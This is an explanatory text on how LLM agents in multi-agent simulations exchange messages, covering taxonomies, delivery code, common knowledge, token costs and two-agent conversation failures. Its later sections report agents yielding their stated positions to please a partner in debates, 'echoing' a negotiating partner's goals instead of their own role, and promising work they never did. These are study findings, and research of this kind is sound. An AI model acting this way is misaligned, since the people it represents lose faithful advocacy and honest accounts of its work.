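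In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) classified communication along nine dimensions, two of which concern senders and receivers. The first is the type of receiver, which can be a nearby agent, any other agent, or a "proxy" that handles messages but doesn't act on the environment. The second is the policy for linking agents. The designer may connect all the agents or only some, or the system may learn the links, with either each agent or a central unit controlling them.

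MS-MARL-GCM and HAMMER both use a proxy that collects the other agents' observations. In MS-MARL-GCM, the proxy is a master agent that announces one common message to all of them. HAMMER's central proxy sends each agent a private message, so it conducts a set of one-to-one exchanges. Both systems have a star-shaped topology, and both count as centralized in Guo and colleagues' classification. Classifying by the number of receivers per message separates two designs that a classification by topology would merge.

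Zhu and colleagues also class a shared memory as a proxy, which puts the store and the hub in one category, though other surveys separate them. They put two systems that learn which agents to connect in the same category because a central unit handles all the messages. By that standard, every simulation of language-model agents has a proxy, because the harness copies each message into the receivers' prompts. It makes more sense to count a relay as a proxy only if it rewrites the text. Under that rule, a moderator that puts the flatmates' messages into its own words is a proxy.

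TarMAC, another learning system, shows why visibility needs separate treatment. Maisonhaute and colleagues use it to illustrate targeted communication, while Zhu and colleagues list it under full communication because every agent's message goes to all the others. Each message carries a signature that receivers use to decide how much weight to give the message. Both descriptions are accurate, since the signature works roughly like a name spoken at the start of a remark that everyone in a meeting can hear.

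### The schemes side by side

The table shows where the three patterns fit in each scheme. "By reach" means that everyone can read and write, but nobody has to reply.

| Scheme and what it classifies | One-to-one | One-to-many | Many-to-many | What fails to map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: structure of a system | One link between peers | The centre's instructions | Decentralized group; message pool, by reach | Layers; reports to the centre |
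| *Beyond Self-Talk*: paradigms | Point-to-point message passing | Broadcast message passing | Blackboard, by reach | Speech acts |
| Qi and colleagues: modes of communication | A message from i to j | No separate category | No separate category | Implicit communication |
| Zou and colleagues: participants | One person, one agent | No separate category | Several people and agents, if they share a chat | Private talks within a larger system |
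| Ni and colleagues: parties represented | Human–AI, human–human, AI–AI | The AI's turns in many-human–AI | Many-human–AI, if the people read each other | Whether a party stands for a person; the replies to the AI |
| Sander and colleagues: protocols | No category | No category | No category | All five dimensions |
| Maisonhaute and colleagues: modes | Targeted, with one receiver | One agent's broadcast | A full round of broadcasts | Networked; no communication |
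| Zhu and colleagues: receivers and links | A proxy's private message | A proxy's common message | Full communication | Reports to the proxy; who controls the links |

### Testing the three-way count

Following Nickerson's method, Sander and colleagues required the categories in each of their dimensions to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The same standard can apply to one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many communication.

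Communication can have one sender or many and one receiver or many, which makes four combinations, but the usual list of three omits many-to-one. Simulations often use this pattern, as when villagers submit ballots, bidders in a contract net send offers to the agent that called for them, or workers report to a hub. One could describe five ballots as five one-to-one messages, which is accurate for the voters, since none of them sees another's vote. But this description omits the fact that the receiver's prompt has to hold all five. Adding many-to-one as a fourth category would easily fix this.

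Counting parties also works poorly when there is no second agent or no receiver. *Beyond Self-Talk* includes communication with oneself, as when an agent reviews its own plan, but a count of parties can reasonably ignore this because nothing passes between agents. A document that no agent fetches from a message pool is harder to classify, because it has an audience but no actual receiver. In human conversation it can be impossible to establish who heard a remark, as Goffman's eavesdroppers show, but the designer of a simulation can count the agents whose prompts contained the message.

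Whether the categories are mutually exclusive depends on the unit being classified, as the "chatroom" of Sprigler and colleagues showed. Counting a whole exchange with its replies as one unit gives each exchange a single label, but the designer still has to define where the exchange ends. On a simulated social network, it might end after the round in which the post appears, or stay open as long as readers can comment. Either rule works if the designer states it and applies it consistently.

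The word "many" can refer to three villagers or 100,000 agents, but Sacks and colleagues found differences even between three-person and four-person conversations. A report on a simulation should therefore give the number of agents.

The more serious objection is that exchanges with the same count can differ in ways that affect the result. The village meeting shows four such differences. The first is visibility. If Karl and Dora can whisper, the meeting is still many-to-many, but some of what they know never reaches Ines. The second is order. If all five villagers write at the same time, only Ines's opening statement can take account of the broken pump, but if she speaks first, everyone's can. The third is the right of reply, which determines whether Karl may ask Ines how she knows, or raise a new subject uninvited. The fourth is persistence, which determines whether Ines's message is still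 in Karl's history when he votes. If the program has cut it to save space, he votes as though nobody had mentioned the pump.

Sander and colleagues considered two of these features for their taxonomy and dropped both. The first, "initiative flow", describes whether only one side can start, both can write during a session that one side has opened, or anyone can start at any time. Most protocols fell into the middle category, and builders could in principle make any of them symmetrical. The second, persistent state, is what a protocol stores beyond a session. Nearly all protocols exchange some lasting description of the agents, and a protocol doesn't determine what the programs at either end save. These are good reasons to leave the features out of a classification of protocols, but they don't apply to simulations, where the designer decides who may start an exchange and what each agent keeps.

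Still, the division into one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many communication is worth keeping. It is easy to remember, which Nickerson and colleagues consider a desirable quality in a taxonomy. It also applies to a single exchange, whereas most published schemes label a whole system. Large systems mix several arrangements, so many of those schemes include a "hybrid" category. A simulated town doesn't need that category if each exchange is classified separately. A chat between two neighbours is one-to-one, a mayor's announcement is one-to-many, and a council meeting is many-to-many. Designers can also use the division to work out which rules are still missing. With two parties, only one agent can reply. With one sender and many receivers, the designer has to decide whether the receivers may answer, and if several may, the program needs turn allocation.

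The count of senders and receivers works best as the start of a slightly longer description. For example, Ines's announcement has one sender and four receivers, all of whom can read it. It comes before any discussion, nobody may answer it, and it stays in every history until the vote. The meeting has five participants, who all read every message and speak in a fixed order. Anyone may reply when their turn comes, and the program keeps the last twenty messages.

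## How a message is delivered, remembered and paid for

A program can't act on a description such as "one sender, four receivers, nobody may answer" unless it stores that information with the message. Five fields are enough:

- *Sender*: the agent that wrote the message. The program should fill this in itself, because a model that signs its own messages may use the wrong name.
- *Addressees*: the agents the message is directed to.
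- *Audience*: all the agents whose histories will include it.
- *Content*: the text.
- *Right of reply*: which readers, if any, may answer within the same exchange.

Addressees and audience cover the part of Goffman's scheme that a program needs. The villagers' messages about the well then look like this:

| Message | Addressees | Audience | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines tells Karl in private | Karl | Karl | Karl |
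| Ines makes an announcement | The other four | The other four | Nobody |
| Ines speaks at the meeting | The other four | The other four | Any of the four |
| Karl asks Ines a question at the meeting | Ines | Everyone but Karl | Ines first |
| Karl whispers to Dora at the meeting | Dora | Dora | Dora |
| Wim casts his vote | The program | No agent | Nobody |

Ines's announcement and her remark at the meeting differ only in the last column. Every message has a single sender, so a reader can tell that a meeting is many-to-many only by seeing the sender field change from one message to the next.

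### The delivery loop

The harness runs the same loop for all these messages:

```
repeat until the exchange ends:
    agent   = choose the next speaker
    output  = call the model with agent's instructions and history
    message = parse output into addressees, audience, content, right of reply
    message.sender = agent

    if agent may not write to everyone in message.audience:
        add an error notice to agent's history
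        log the failed attempt
        start the loop again

    for each reader in message.audience, and for agent itself:
        add message to that reader's history
    add message, with its audience and the time, to the log
```

The log contains every message, but no agent reads it. The designer can use it later to check, for example, what Karl had read before he voted. In this version, the program delivers each message before calling the next agent. If the agents should write at the same time, the program calls all of them first and delivers their messages afterwards.

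An agent remembers its own remarks only if the program adds them to its history. AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building systems of agents, does not deliver a broadcast back to the agent that published it, even if that agent subscribes to such messages, because doing so could start an infinite loop. The programmer has to save the agent's own words separately.

In AutoGen, whether a sender can get a reply also depends on how it sends the message. Microsoft's *Message and Communication* explains that an agent can wait for an answer to a direct message, but AutoGen discards any answer to a broadcast. If the receiver of a direct message fails while handling it, the sender finds out, but the publisher of a broadcast isn't told about such failures. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* adds that the publisher names a topic instead of choosing its readers, and the program delivers the message to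 the agents that subscribe to that topic, if any.

In *Allen* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the sender decides whether a message needs a reply and marks it accordingly. A central queue holds the message until a dispatcher delivers it. If the message needs a reply, the program obliges the receiver to send one by adding the step "send message" to its to-do list. Otherwise it adds "process message". A conversation ends when one of the agents marks its latest message as needing no reply, so two agents that never do so will go on talking. The sender can also choose to do nothing else until every reply has arrived, so an announcement that asks four agents for replies can hold up its sender until the slowest one answers.

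### Public and direct messages

Some simulators have no audience field. The original Sotopia, which simulates social encounters between two agents, compiles one record of each turn and gives it to both. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because, with only two agents, there is no third party to hide anything from. If Dora joined Ines and Karl, the same code would show her everything Ines wrote to Karl.

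YS and colleagues therefore added a public channel and a direct one, with a single "to" field to choose between them. If an agent leaves the field empty, the program delivers the message to everyone. If the agent fills in names, only those agents receive it. Each turn, the program compiles a separate record for every agent, containing the public messages, the direct messages addressed to that agent, and the agent's own messages. The "to" field used by Sprigler and colleagues also decided who spoke next, whereas in SOTOPIA-TOM the agents take turns in a fixed order whatever the field contains. The field still sets both the addressees and the audience, so if Karl wants to question Ines in front of the whole village, he has to leave it empty and put her name in the text.

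The team tested six models on 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. An agent's prompt lists which facts it may share publicly, which it may share only in direct messages, and which it must keep secret. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. Another model read the transcripts and scored them.

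With basic instructions, the agents sent only 12.6% of their messages directly, and 30.9% of the scenarios contained at least one serious leak. A prompt that made the agent check the channel before writing raised the share of direct messages to 24.1%, more than any other method. An extra model call before each turn, used to work out what the other agents knew and wanted, raised the share only to 20.6% but prevented more leaks, leaving them in 12.8% of scenarios. Agents evidently need to judge which facts are sensitive, and encouraging privacy in general doesn't give them that judgement.

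The agents were worst at asking for information. When an agent failed to request a fact properly, it usually had not asked at all (79.8% of cases). Otherwise it had asked the wrong agent (10.3%) or used the wrong channel (9.9%). Conversations lasted about 18 rounds, but the agents shared most of the information they exchanged in the first four, then repeated themselves or wrote little of substance. The best combination, GPT-5 with the extra model call, scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines sharing, asking, speed and privacy.

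### Answers that no agent reads

A message can also have no audience, like the off-the-record answers in the debates that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues ran between pairs of agents. At each turn, the program called the agent four times, first to fill in a questionnaire and give a free answer off the record, then to do both again in public. Only the public free answer went into the shared history, so even the agent that wrote an off-the-record answer never saw it again.

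The study covered 750 debates of five rounds each, with ten models, three scenarios, five versions of the relationship between the agents, and five repeats of each combination. Giving an agent a reason to please its partner raised the share of opposite answers from about 3% to about 40%. Backstories that strengthened the agent's own position produced a rate of 0.5%, and the partner, which had no reason to give way, stayed at 0.6%. These comparisons make it unlikely that just any backstory would have had the same effect.

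The rate also depended on the kind of pressure. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 31% when the agent owed its partner something from the past, and zero when the agent only expected to need the partner in future. In a debate about a promotion, one agent said off the record that it had sided with the committee partly to honour its sponsor's influence, and that the evidence for the promotion "remains insufficient".

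Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that the off-the-record answer does not reveal the model's beliefs. The promise of confidentiality is itself a cue. People in human writing often voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on that writing may produce doubts because the prompt describes that kind of scene.

The audience therefore matters when the program delivers a message and, if the prompt mentions the readers, when the model writes it. The audience described in the prompt can differ from the actual one. For example, a designer can tell an agent that its answer will be confidential and then have the program send it to the whole village.

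### One broadcast or four private messages

Zhou and colleagues treat every message as one-to-one, so a broadcast is split into a separate message for each recipient. If Ines announces that the pump is broken, the program makes four copies and sends one to each of Karl, Dora, Felix and Wim. Their histories then contain the same sentence as they would after a true broadcast. But if Karl's copy is labelled only "from Ines to Karl", he can't know that Dora has one too.

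Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give exact definitions for this difference. Let φ be a fact, such as "the pump is broken". Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, E³φ adds another level, and so on. A fact is common knowledge, Cφ, if all the levels hold:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

After four private messages, Eφ is true in the village. E²φ is false, because Karl doesn't know that Dora knows.

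A well-known puzzle shows why the higher levels can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known from their father's remark that he was the muddy one. Since he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

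Suppose the father had instead told each child the same thing in secret. Alice would then have no reason to think that Bob had heard it, so she would learn nothing from his first "no". As Halpern and Moses point out, the private remarks would not have helped the children.

Whether this affects a simulation depends on what the agents have to do. If the villagers only vote on the repair, each can decide once they know the pump is broken, so four private copies of the message should work as well as an announcement. But suppose lifting the pump out takes all five of them, and anyone who turns up without the others wastes a morning. Karl then has to consider whether Dora will come, which depends on what she knows and what she thinks he knows.

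People are very sensitive to how a message is delivered. In an experiment reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to risk working with a partner. They were more willing when a loudspeaker had announced the possible earnings to both than when a messenger had informed both or when each had found out separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% chose to cooperate with private knowledge, just under half with shared knowledge, and about 90% with common knowledge.

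The evidence on language models is less direct. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested whether models could choose the same word as another player by considering what that player knew. They did best when both players had the same information, though even then most models failed to find the appropriate word in more than half the trials. When the players had different information, success fell to around 20–30%. This fits the idea that agents coordinate better when they share information, but the test didn't compare a broadcast with private copies of the same message. An experiment that did would be easy to run, since only the label on each copy has to change.

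A designer who splits broadcasts can avoid the problem by printing the full list of receivers on every copy, as an email lists the people in "cc" but not those in "bcc". The instructions should also state that everyone on the list receives the message. Halpern and Moses make the same assumption about the father, whose remark becomes common knowledge only if it is already common knowledge that the children hear whatever he announces.

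Halpern and Moses also prove that a group cannot attain common knowledge through messages that may fail to arrive. An acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because it can get lost too. Most simulations run on a network that never loses a message, but a program that cuts old messages from histories brings back some of the doubt, since Karl can't tell whether the announcement is still in Dora's prompt. Halpern and Moses also describe processors whose knowledge consists of the contents of one common memory. All the levels of group knowledge coincide for these processors. A meeting comes close to this if every prompt contains the same complete transcript and the agents' instructions include that fact.

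*DICE* (2026) makes the designer's choice part of a mathematical model. Agents have private histories and a shared public record, and a function G determines what the record shows of their actions. If G always gives the same output, the agents learn nothing from one another. If every combination of actions gives a different output, all their actions are public. Most simulations fall between these two extremes.

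### Spreading one fact

A broadcast spreads the news about the pump with one written message, which enters four histories at once. Pairs need at least four messages, because each of the other villagers must be told. They also need at least the three rounds counted earlier, because the number of villagers who know can at most double each round. For N agents talking in pairs, the minimum is N − 1 messages and log₂ N rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 agents, that is 999 messages but only ten rounds, so talking in pairs is slower than broadcasting, but not prohibitively slow.

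The amount of reading is the same in both cases. If a message has 100 tokens (the words and pieces of words in which models process text), each of the four villagers reads 100 tokens. But passing the message on in pairs takes 400 tokens of writing instead of 100. It also leaves the villagers unsure who else has heard. Everyone ends up knowing about the pump, but Wim, who heard about it from Karl, may not know whether Dora has.

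The comparison changes if every villager has something to tell. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a standard model of gossip in which each agent starts with one secret, and two agents who call each other exchange all the secrets they know. Five villagers can then pool everything in six calls: Wim and Ines, Ines and Karl, Dora and Felix, Ines and Dora, Karl and Felix, and finally Wim and Ines. With broadcasts, they would need five. Calls between pairs are nearly as efficient as broadcasts for pooling information if the agents pass on everything they have heard, but language models often don't, as the agents in SOTOPIA-TOM showed.

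### Passing messages along a graph

If the graph doesn't let two agents write to each other, other agents have to pass their messages on. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests how reliably language models do this. Each agent starts with an encrypted text that only one other agent can decode. It knows which agent that is and can see the whole graph, but it may write only to its neighbours, and the sending tool returns an error for any other receiver. The text must therefore travel from neighbour to neighbour, and the decoded version must come back, which takes at least 2d messages if the decoder is d steps away. The minimum for a whole run is thus known in advance. With 25 agents, it is 96 messages on a star, where every other agent is connected to a hub, and 624 on a chain.

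On the star, five of the eleven models tested completed the task for every agent with exactly 96 messages. On the chain, the same five succeeded for between 36% and 91% of the agents. Even the most successful, GLM-5.2, completed the task for all 25 agents in only one of three runs. These five models sent at most about 4% of their messages on the chain in the wrong direction, but small error rates add up over long routes. The average request on this chain needs about 25 messages, and if each message had a 1% chance of going permanently astray, 22% of the requests would fail.

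Weaker models failed in different ways. On the chain, Qwen3.5-4B sent 40% of its messages in the wrong direction, and 83% were repeats. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models did not send several messages in one turn. When two requests arrived together, they dealt with one and dropped the other. Success rates also don't account for wasted messages. GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 messages on the chain, twice the minimum, because 45% were duplicates.

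These results come from messages with fixed fields for the owner, the encrypted text and the destination. When agents could write to each other in ordinary language instead, seven of the eleven models did better and four did worse. The number of messages rose for some models and fell for others. On the chain, it nearly doubled for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 581 to 1,139, but fell by more than half for GLM-5.2.

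The task is artificial, most settings had only three runs, and all the models had downloadable weights. Still, there seems little reason to give a model a job that ordinary code does perfectly. Unless the simulation is about rumours or chains of command, the model should only name the receiver, and the program should deliver the message. The program should also check the name. In SOTOPIA-TOM, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B lost points because they sometimes broke the required format or addressed messages to the wrong names.

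### What the reading costs

Companies that run language models charge for the tokens in each prompt as well as for those the model writes. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, an agent has to reread its history every time it speaks. Suppose Ines and Karl exchange 20 messages of 100 tokens each, and ignore the instructions for now. The agent writing the first message reads nothing, the one writing the second reads 100 tokens, and the one writing the last reads 1,900. Together they read 19,000 tokens to write 2,000.

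A 20-message meeting of five villagers costs the same if they speak one at a time. Each remark goes into every agent's history, but a history costs nothing until the program calls that agent, and the program calls only the speaker. The other arrangements have different costs. In the table, m is the number of messages in a conversation or meeting, L is their length in tokens, and N is the number of agents.

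| Arrangement | Model calls | Tokens read | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 20 messages | 20 | 19,000 | L·m(m − 1)/2 |
| All ten pairs, 20 messages each | 200 | 190,000 | N(N − 1)/2 · L·m(m − 1)/2 |
| Meeting, one speaker at a time | 20 | 19,000 | L·m(m − 1)/2 |
| Meeting, four simultaneous rounds of five | 20 | 15,000 | L·m(m − N)/2 |
| Meeting, all five called at every turn | 100 | 95,000 | N·L·m(m − 1)/2 |

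Simultaneous rounds save 4,000 tokens because no villager reads the other messages from the same round. In the last arrangement, the program asks all five villagers before every turn whether they want to speak, then lets one speak. This makes the conversation livelier but uses five times as many tokens.

The village meeting costs more than a few short private talks, but much less than letting every pair talk at length. The ten long pair conversations also produce 200 messages, compared with 20 in the meeting. If each pair exchanged only two messages, the total would also be 20, but the agents would read just 1,000 tokens because no history would hold more than one message.

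The 190,000 figure assumes that Karl forgets his talk with Ines before he meets Dora. If every villager has one conversation after another and keeps them all in the prompt, the total rises to 790,000. Including 200 tokens of instructions in every call adds 4,000 tokens to the one-at-a-time meeting, 20,000 to the meeting that calls everyone, and 40,000 to the ten pairs.

When agents reread the whole conversation at every step, the total number of tokens they read grows with the square of the number of messages, so a meeting twice as long uses about four times as many tokens. *Green SARC* (2026) proves this for any loop in which each step adds the same amount of text and resends the whole. But in the 8,902 recorded chats between people and assistants that *Green SARC* examined, the total number of prompt tokens flattened out as the chats went on. These chats weren't simulations, but they suggest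 that the quadratic growth comes from resending everything rather than from conversation itself.

The obvious remedy is to limit the length of the prompt. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares full histories with a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens per turn, when each turn adds 500 tokens. The full histories use about six times as many tokens over 100 turns, and about 13 times as many over 200. In the debates that *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) analyses, agents read only the original question and the answers from the previous round. The same limit would reduce the four simultaneous rounds in the village from 15,000 tokens to 7,500, not counting the question. In the paper's own method, agents also choose which of those answers to keep, but this uses tokens too because they have to read all the answers first.

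Another way is to have fewer agents read each other. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) counts how often one agent reads another's latest message. If all n agents read each other in each of T rounds, this happens T·n(n − 1) times, or 80 times for five agents and four rounds. If a leader consults at most k others per round, and only the leader and those it consults read messages, it happens at most 2kT times. With two consulted agents and four rounds, that is at most 16 times, whether the group has five members or a hundred.

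All these savings come from having some agent read less text. If the villagers speak in a fixed order and each prompt holds only the last five messages, the one-at-a-time meeting reads 8,500 tokens instead of 19,000. But if Ines mentions the pump in the first message, that message is no longer in the prompt by Karl's second turn, and he goes back to blaming the dry summer unless somebody has repeated the news.

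## One-to-one: conversations between two agents

A conversation between two agents uses the simplest form of the delivery loop. The designer writes one prompt for each agent, the program calls the agents alternately, and a stopping rule ends the exchange. Each message has only one possible reader, who is also the next speaker, so the program needs no "to" field.

### One history, two views

The program still has to keep track of who wrote what. Chat models are trained on conversations between a "user", who asks, and an "assistant", who answers, and the model always writes the assistant's part. When two such models talk, the program has to label each model's own messages "assistant" and its partner's messages "user" in that model's prompt. The same message therefore has a different label in each prompt.

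Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, describe a tidy way to do this. The program stores a neutral history, a list of pairs (sₖ, cₖ), where sₖ is the speaker of message k and cₖ is its text. Before it calls agent i, it replaces every speaker's name with a label, which is SELF if sₖ = i and PARTNER otherwise. The texts and their order stay as they were. If Ines opens the conversation, the labels come out like this:

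| Message | Speaker in the stored history | Label in Ines's prompt | Label in Karl's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines | SELF | PARTNER |
| 2 | Karl | PARTNER | SELF |
| 3 | Ines | SELF | PARTNER |

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) presented an early system of this kind. A person supplied an idea, such as a trading bot, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate model turned the idea into a specific task. The trader then gave one instruction at a time, and the programmer answered each with a solution. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The team produced 25,000 conversations from 50 roles on each side and ten tasks for every combination.

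CAMEL had five stopping rules. A conversation ended when the trader wrote an agreed end-of-task marker, when the trader had given no instruction for three rounds, when the programmer gave an instruction, when either agent reached the model's length limit, or after 40 messages, a limit that kept costs down.

In 453 votes, people preferred the solution from the two agents' conversation 76.3% of the time and a single answer from the same model 10.4% of the time, with the rest draws. However, GPT-4 had first summarized each conversation into a finished solution, which may explain some of the difference.

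### Swapped roles and endless goodbyes

CAMEL's prompts contained the line "Never flip roles!" because the programmer, who was supposed to follow the trader's instructions, would start giving instructions, and the trader would carry them out. In other conversations the programmer repeated the instruction back, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely. In a few cases the agents wrote that they were stuck in a loop but still continued it.

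CAMEL's fixed format made flips easy to count. *Under the Surface* (2024) searched its conversations for the words "Instruction:" and "Solution:" and recorded a flip when one of them appeared in the wrong agent's message. It treated messages with neither word as interruptions, and these were often apologies or empty praise. The check takes little effort, but it misses an agent that uses the right label while pursuing its partner's aims.

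In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked for that subtler failure in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer and a seller. An agent "echoes" when it gives up its own role and takes on its partner's language or goals. In one case, an agent booking a hotel room began to write like the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted the package it proposed. GPT-5 echoed in 2–10% of conversations, depending on what was for sale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64–73%. The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning didn't reduce echoing further.

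About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, so a designer who counts only completed deals won't notice the echoing. Customers echoed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data contains more examples of the seller's side. In consultations between a doctor and a patient, where the roles are less equal, most models echoed much less.

Telling agents not to take their partner's side helped a little. Making them state their role in a separate field of every message worked better, reducing echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. The program forwarded only the message text to the partner, so the benefit must have come from the writer stating its own role.

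Luo and Laban got an even better result with SELF and PARTNER labels in the history. With an ordinary concatenated history, human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on which models were paired. With the labels, they found none in any of the nine pairings. A judge model still flagged 3–24% of the labelled conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about rates that come from a judge alone. The rates in *Echoing* come from a judge alone, though people agreed with that judge in 91.1% of the cases they checked.

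Confused labels can't fully explain the echoing, because the customers and sellers already had separate histories and echoed anyway. Luo and Laban's clients were also asking for advice, a setting closer to the medical consultations, where echoing was rarer. Correct labels are clearly worth having, but a designer of negotiations should probably use the role field as well.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still have trouble ending conversations. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of the open-ended conversations between copies of that model ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude. Later systems therefore use other ways to end conversations. The customers and sellers had a tool for this. In SPASM, a separate model starts reading the latest messages after a set number of turns and ends the conversation when it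 finds a natural close, such as thanks or a farewell. SPASM also limits each agent to 25 turns in case the separate model misses the close.

### Persona drift

An agent can keep its role and still lose its character. *Persona drift* is a gradual departure from the character or instructions in an agent's prompt. Asking the agent about itself during the conversation would affect what came next, because the question and answer would enter the history. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, solved this by putting probe questions to copies of the conversation:

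1. Two copies of one model receive different instructions. One, for example, must always reply in French, and the other must always be joyful.
2. The agents talk for eight rounds, beginning with a randomly chosen question.
3. For each round, the program takes the history up to that point, replaces the partner's latest message with a probe, such as a question about what tourists do in London, and calls the tested agent again.
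4. A short program scores the new answer from 0 to 1. For the French speaker, the score is the estimated probability that the answer is in French.

In 200 conversations between agents with randomly paired instructions, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which the team measured by asking it the partner's probe question instead of its own. In this example, the French speaker would slip into English and become more joyful.

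The team suspected the model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the instructions stayed almost level while the agent wrote a message, then dropped sharply between turns. The two declines occur together, but that doesn't prove one causes the other. Both models date from 2023.

Luo and Laban used probes that don't need a fixed rule for the right answer. They asked about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again during it, and converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Drift at turn t is then

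1 − cos(E(A⁽⁰⁾), E(A⁽ᵗ⁾)),

where A⁽⁰⁾ is the first answer, A⁽ᵗ⁾ the answer at turn t, and E the embedding. The SELF and PARTNER labels reduced drift in concerns and emotions for all three models tested, and in motivation for two of them.

A model can also stop behaving like its character but still describe it correctly when asked. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured behaviour in the conversation itself. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, an agent played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two smaller models with downloadable weights. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

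Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end there was little sign of ADHD. The team tried inserting three kinds of text into the student's prompt. Each insertion applied to only one reply, and it was neither shown to the friend nor saved in the history.

| Inserted text | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
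| The whole persona again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about behaviours that had become too weak or too strong | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages cover the period after the second rating, when the insertions could first have an effect. Inserting the first two kinds of text only once the ratings showed drift worked no better overall than inserting them at fixed times.

The 87% calls for some caution because the model that wrote those instructions was given how far the student had moved on each of the 18 symptoms, and the judges then scored the same 18 symptoms. The judges were also the same four models that played the student. The targeted instructions probably help, though no method stopped the decline. The study can't show how much more convincing they would have made the student seem to a teacher.

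The subject of a conversation also affects how an agent behaves. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity along a direction that separates its usual assistant character from others. In conversations with a user played by GPT-5, Qwen 3 32B stayed close to that character when discussing coding or writing. It moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A test on everyday tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a simulated therapy session.

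### Where conversations settle

Two agents that keep drifting may end up in a predictable state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this with debates on 20 topics, from the death penalty to school uniforms. One agent received a reason to support a proposal and the other a reason to oppose it. Each debate opened with a neutral remark and lasted 20 turns. Either the same model took both sides ("self-play") or two different models debated each other ("mixed play"). Seven models had full-length debates, but Claude 4.5 Opus debated only itself, for ten turns, to save money.

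Ko and Geiping represented each message by an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences come mostly from how a model argues rather than from the subject. In self-play, the debates started close together and then separated, and each model's final messages gathered in their own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, after the states to which a physical system tends to return.

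To measure how separate the basins are, they calculated a score for each model A:

S(A) = min over B ≠ A of d²(A, B) / W(A).

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final message of A and one of B. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but this test is impossible to fail. If μ is the centre of a model's final messages, then

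d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

so the score can't be below 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

Other checks support the weaker claim that each model seems to have a recognizable tendency, but with a broad basin. The final messages clustered slightly by model (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1) and not by topic (−0.032), and random relabelling showed that the clustering by model was unlikely to be chance. Models also diverged from one another when both agents had neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected debates ended similarly.

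In mixed play, the models usually moved towards each other, though not equally. Let s_A and s_B be the points where A and B end up on a topic in self-play, and m the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards its partner's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665, although nano had only one partner. In debates with Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, Haiku moved much less than its partner did. With Qwen 3.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

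Overall, the two endpoints were 23.6% closer in mixed play than in self-play. The two GPT models' endpoints were 68% closer, while those of Grok and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart. Models also moved sideways, by about 0.8 times the distance between the self-play endpoints. Some of this sideways movement is ordinary variation between debates, but it means a mixed debate isn't simply an average of its two models.

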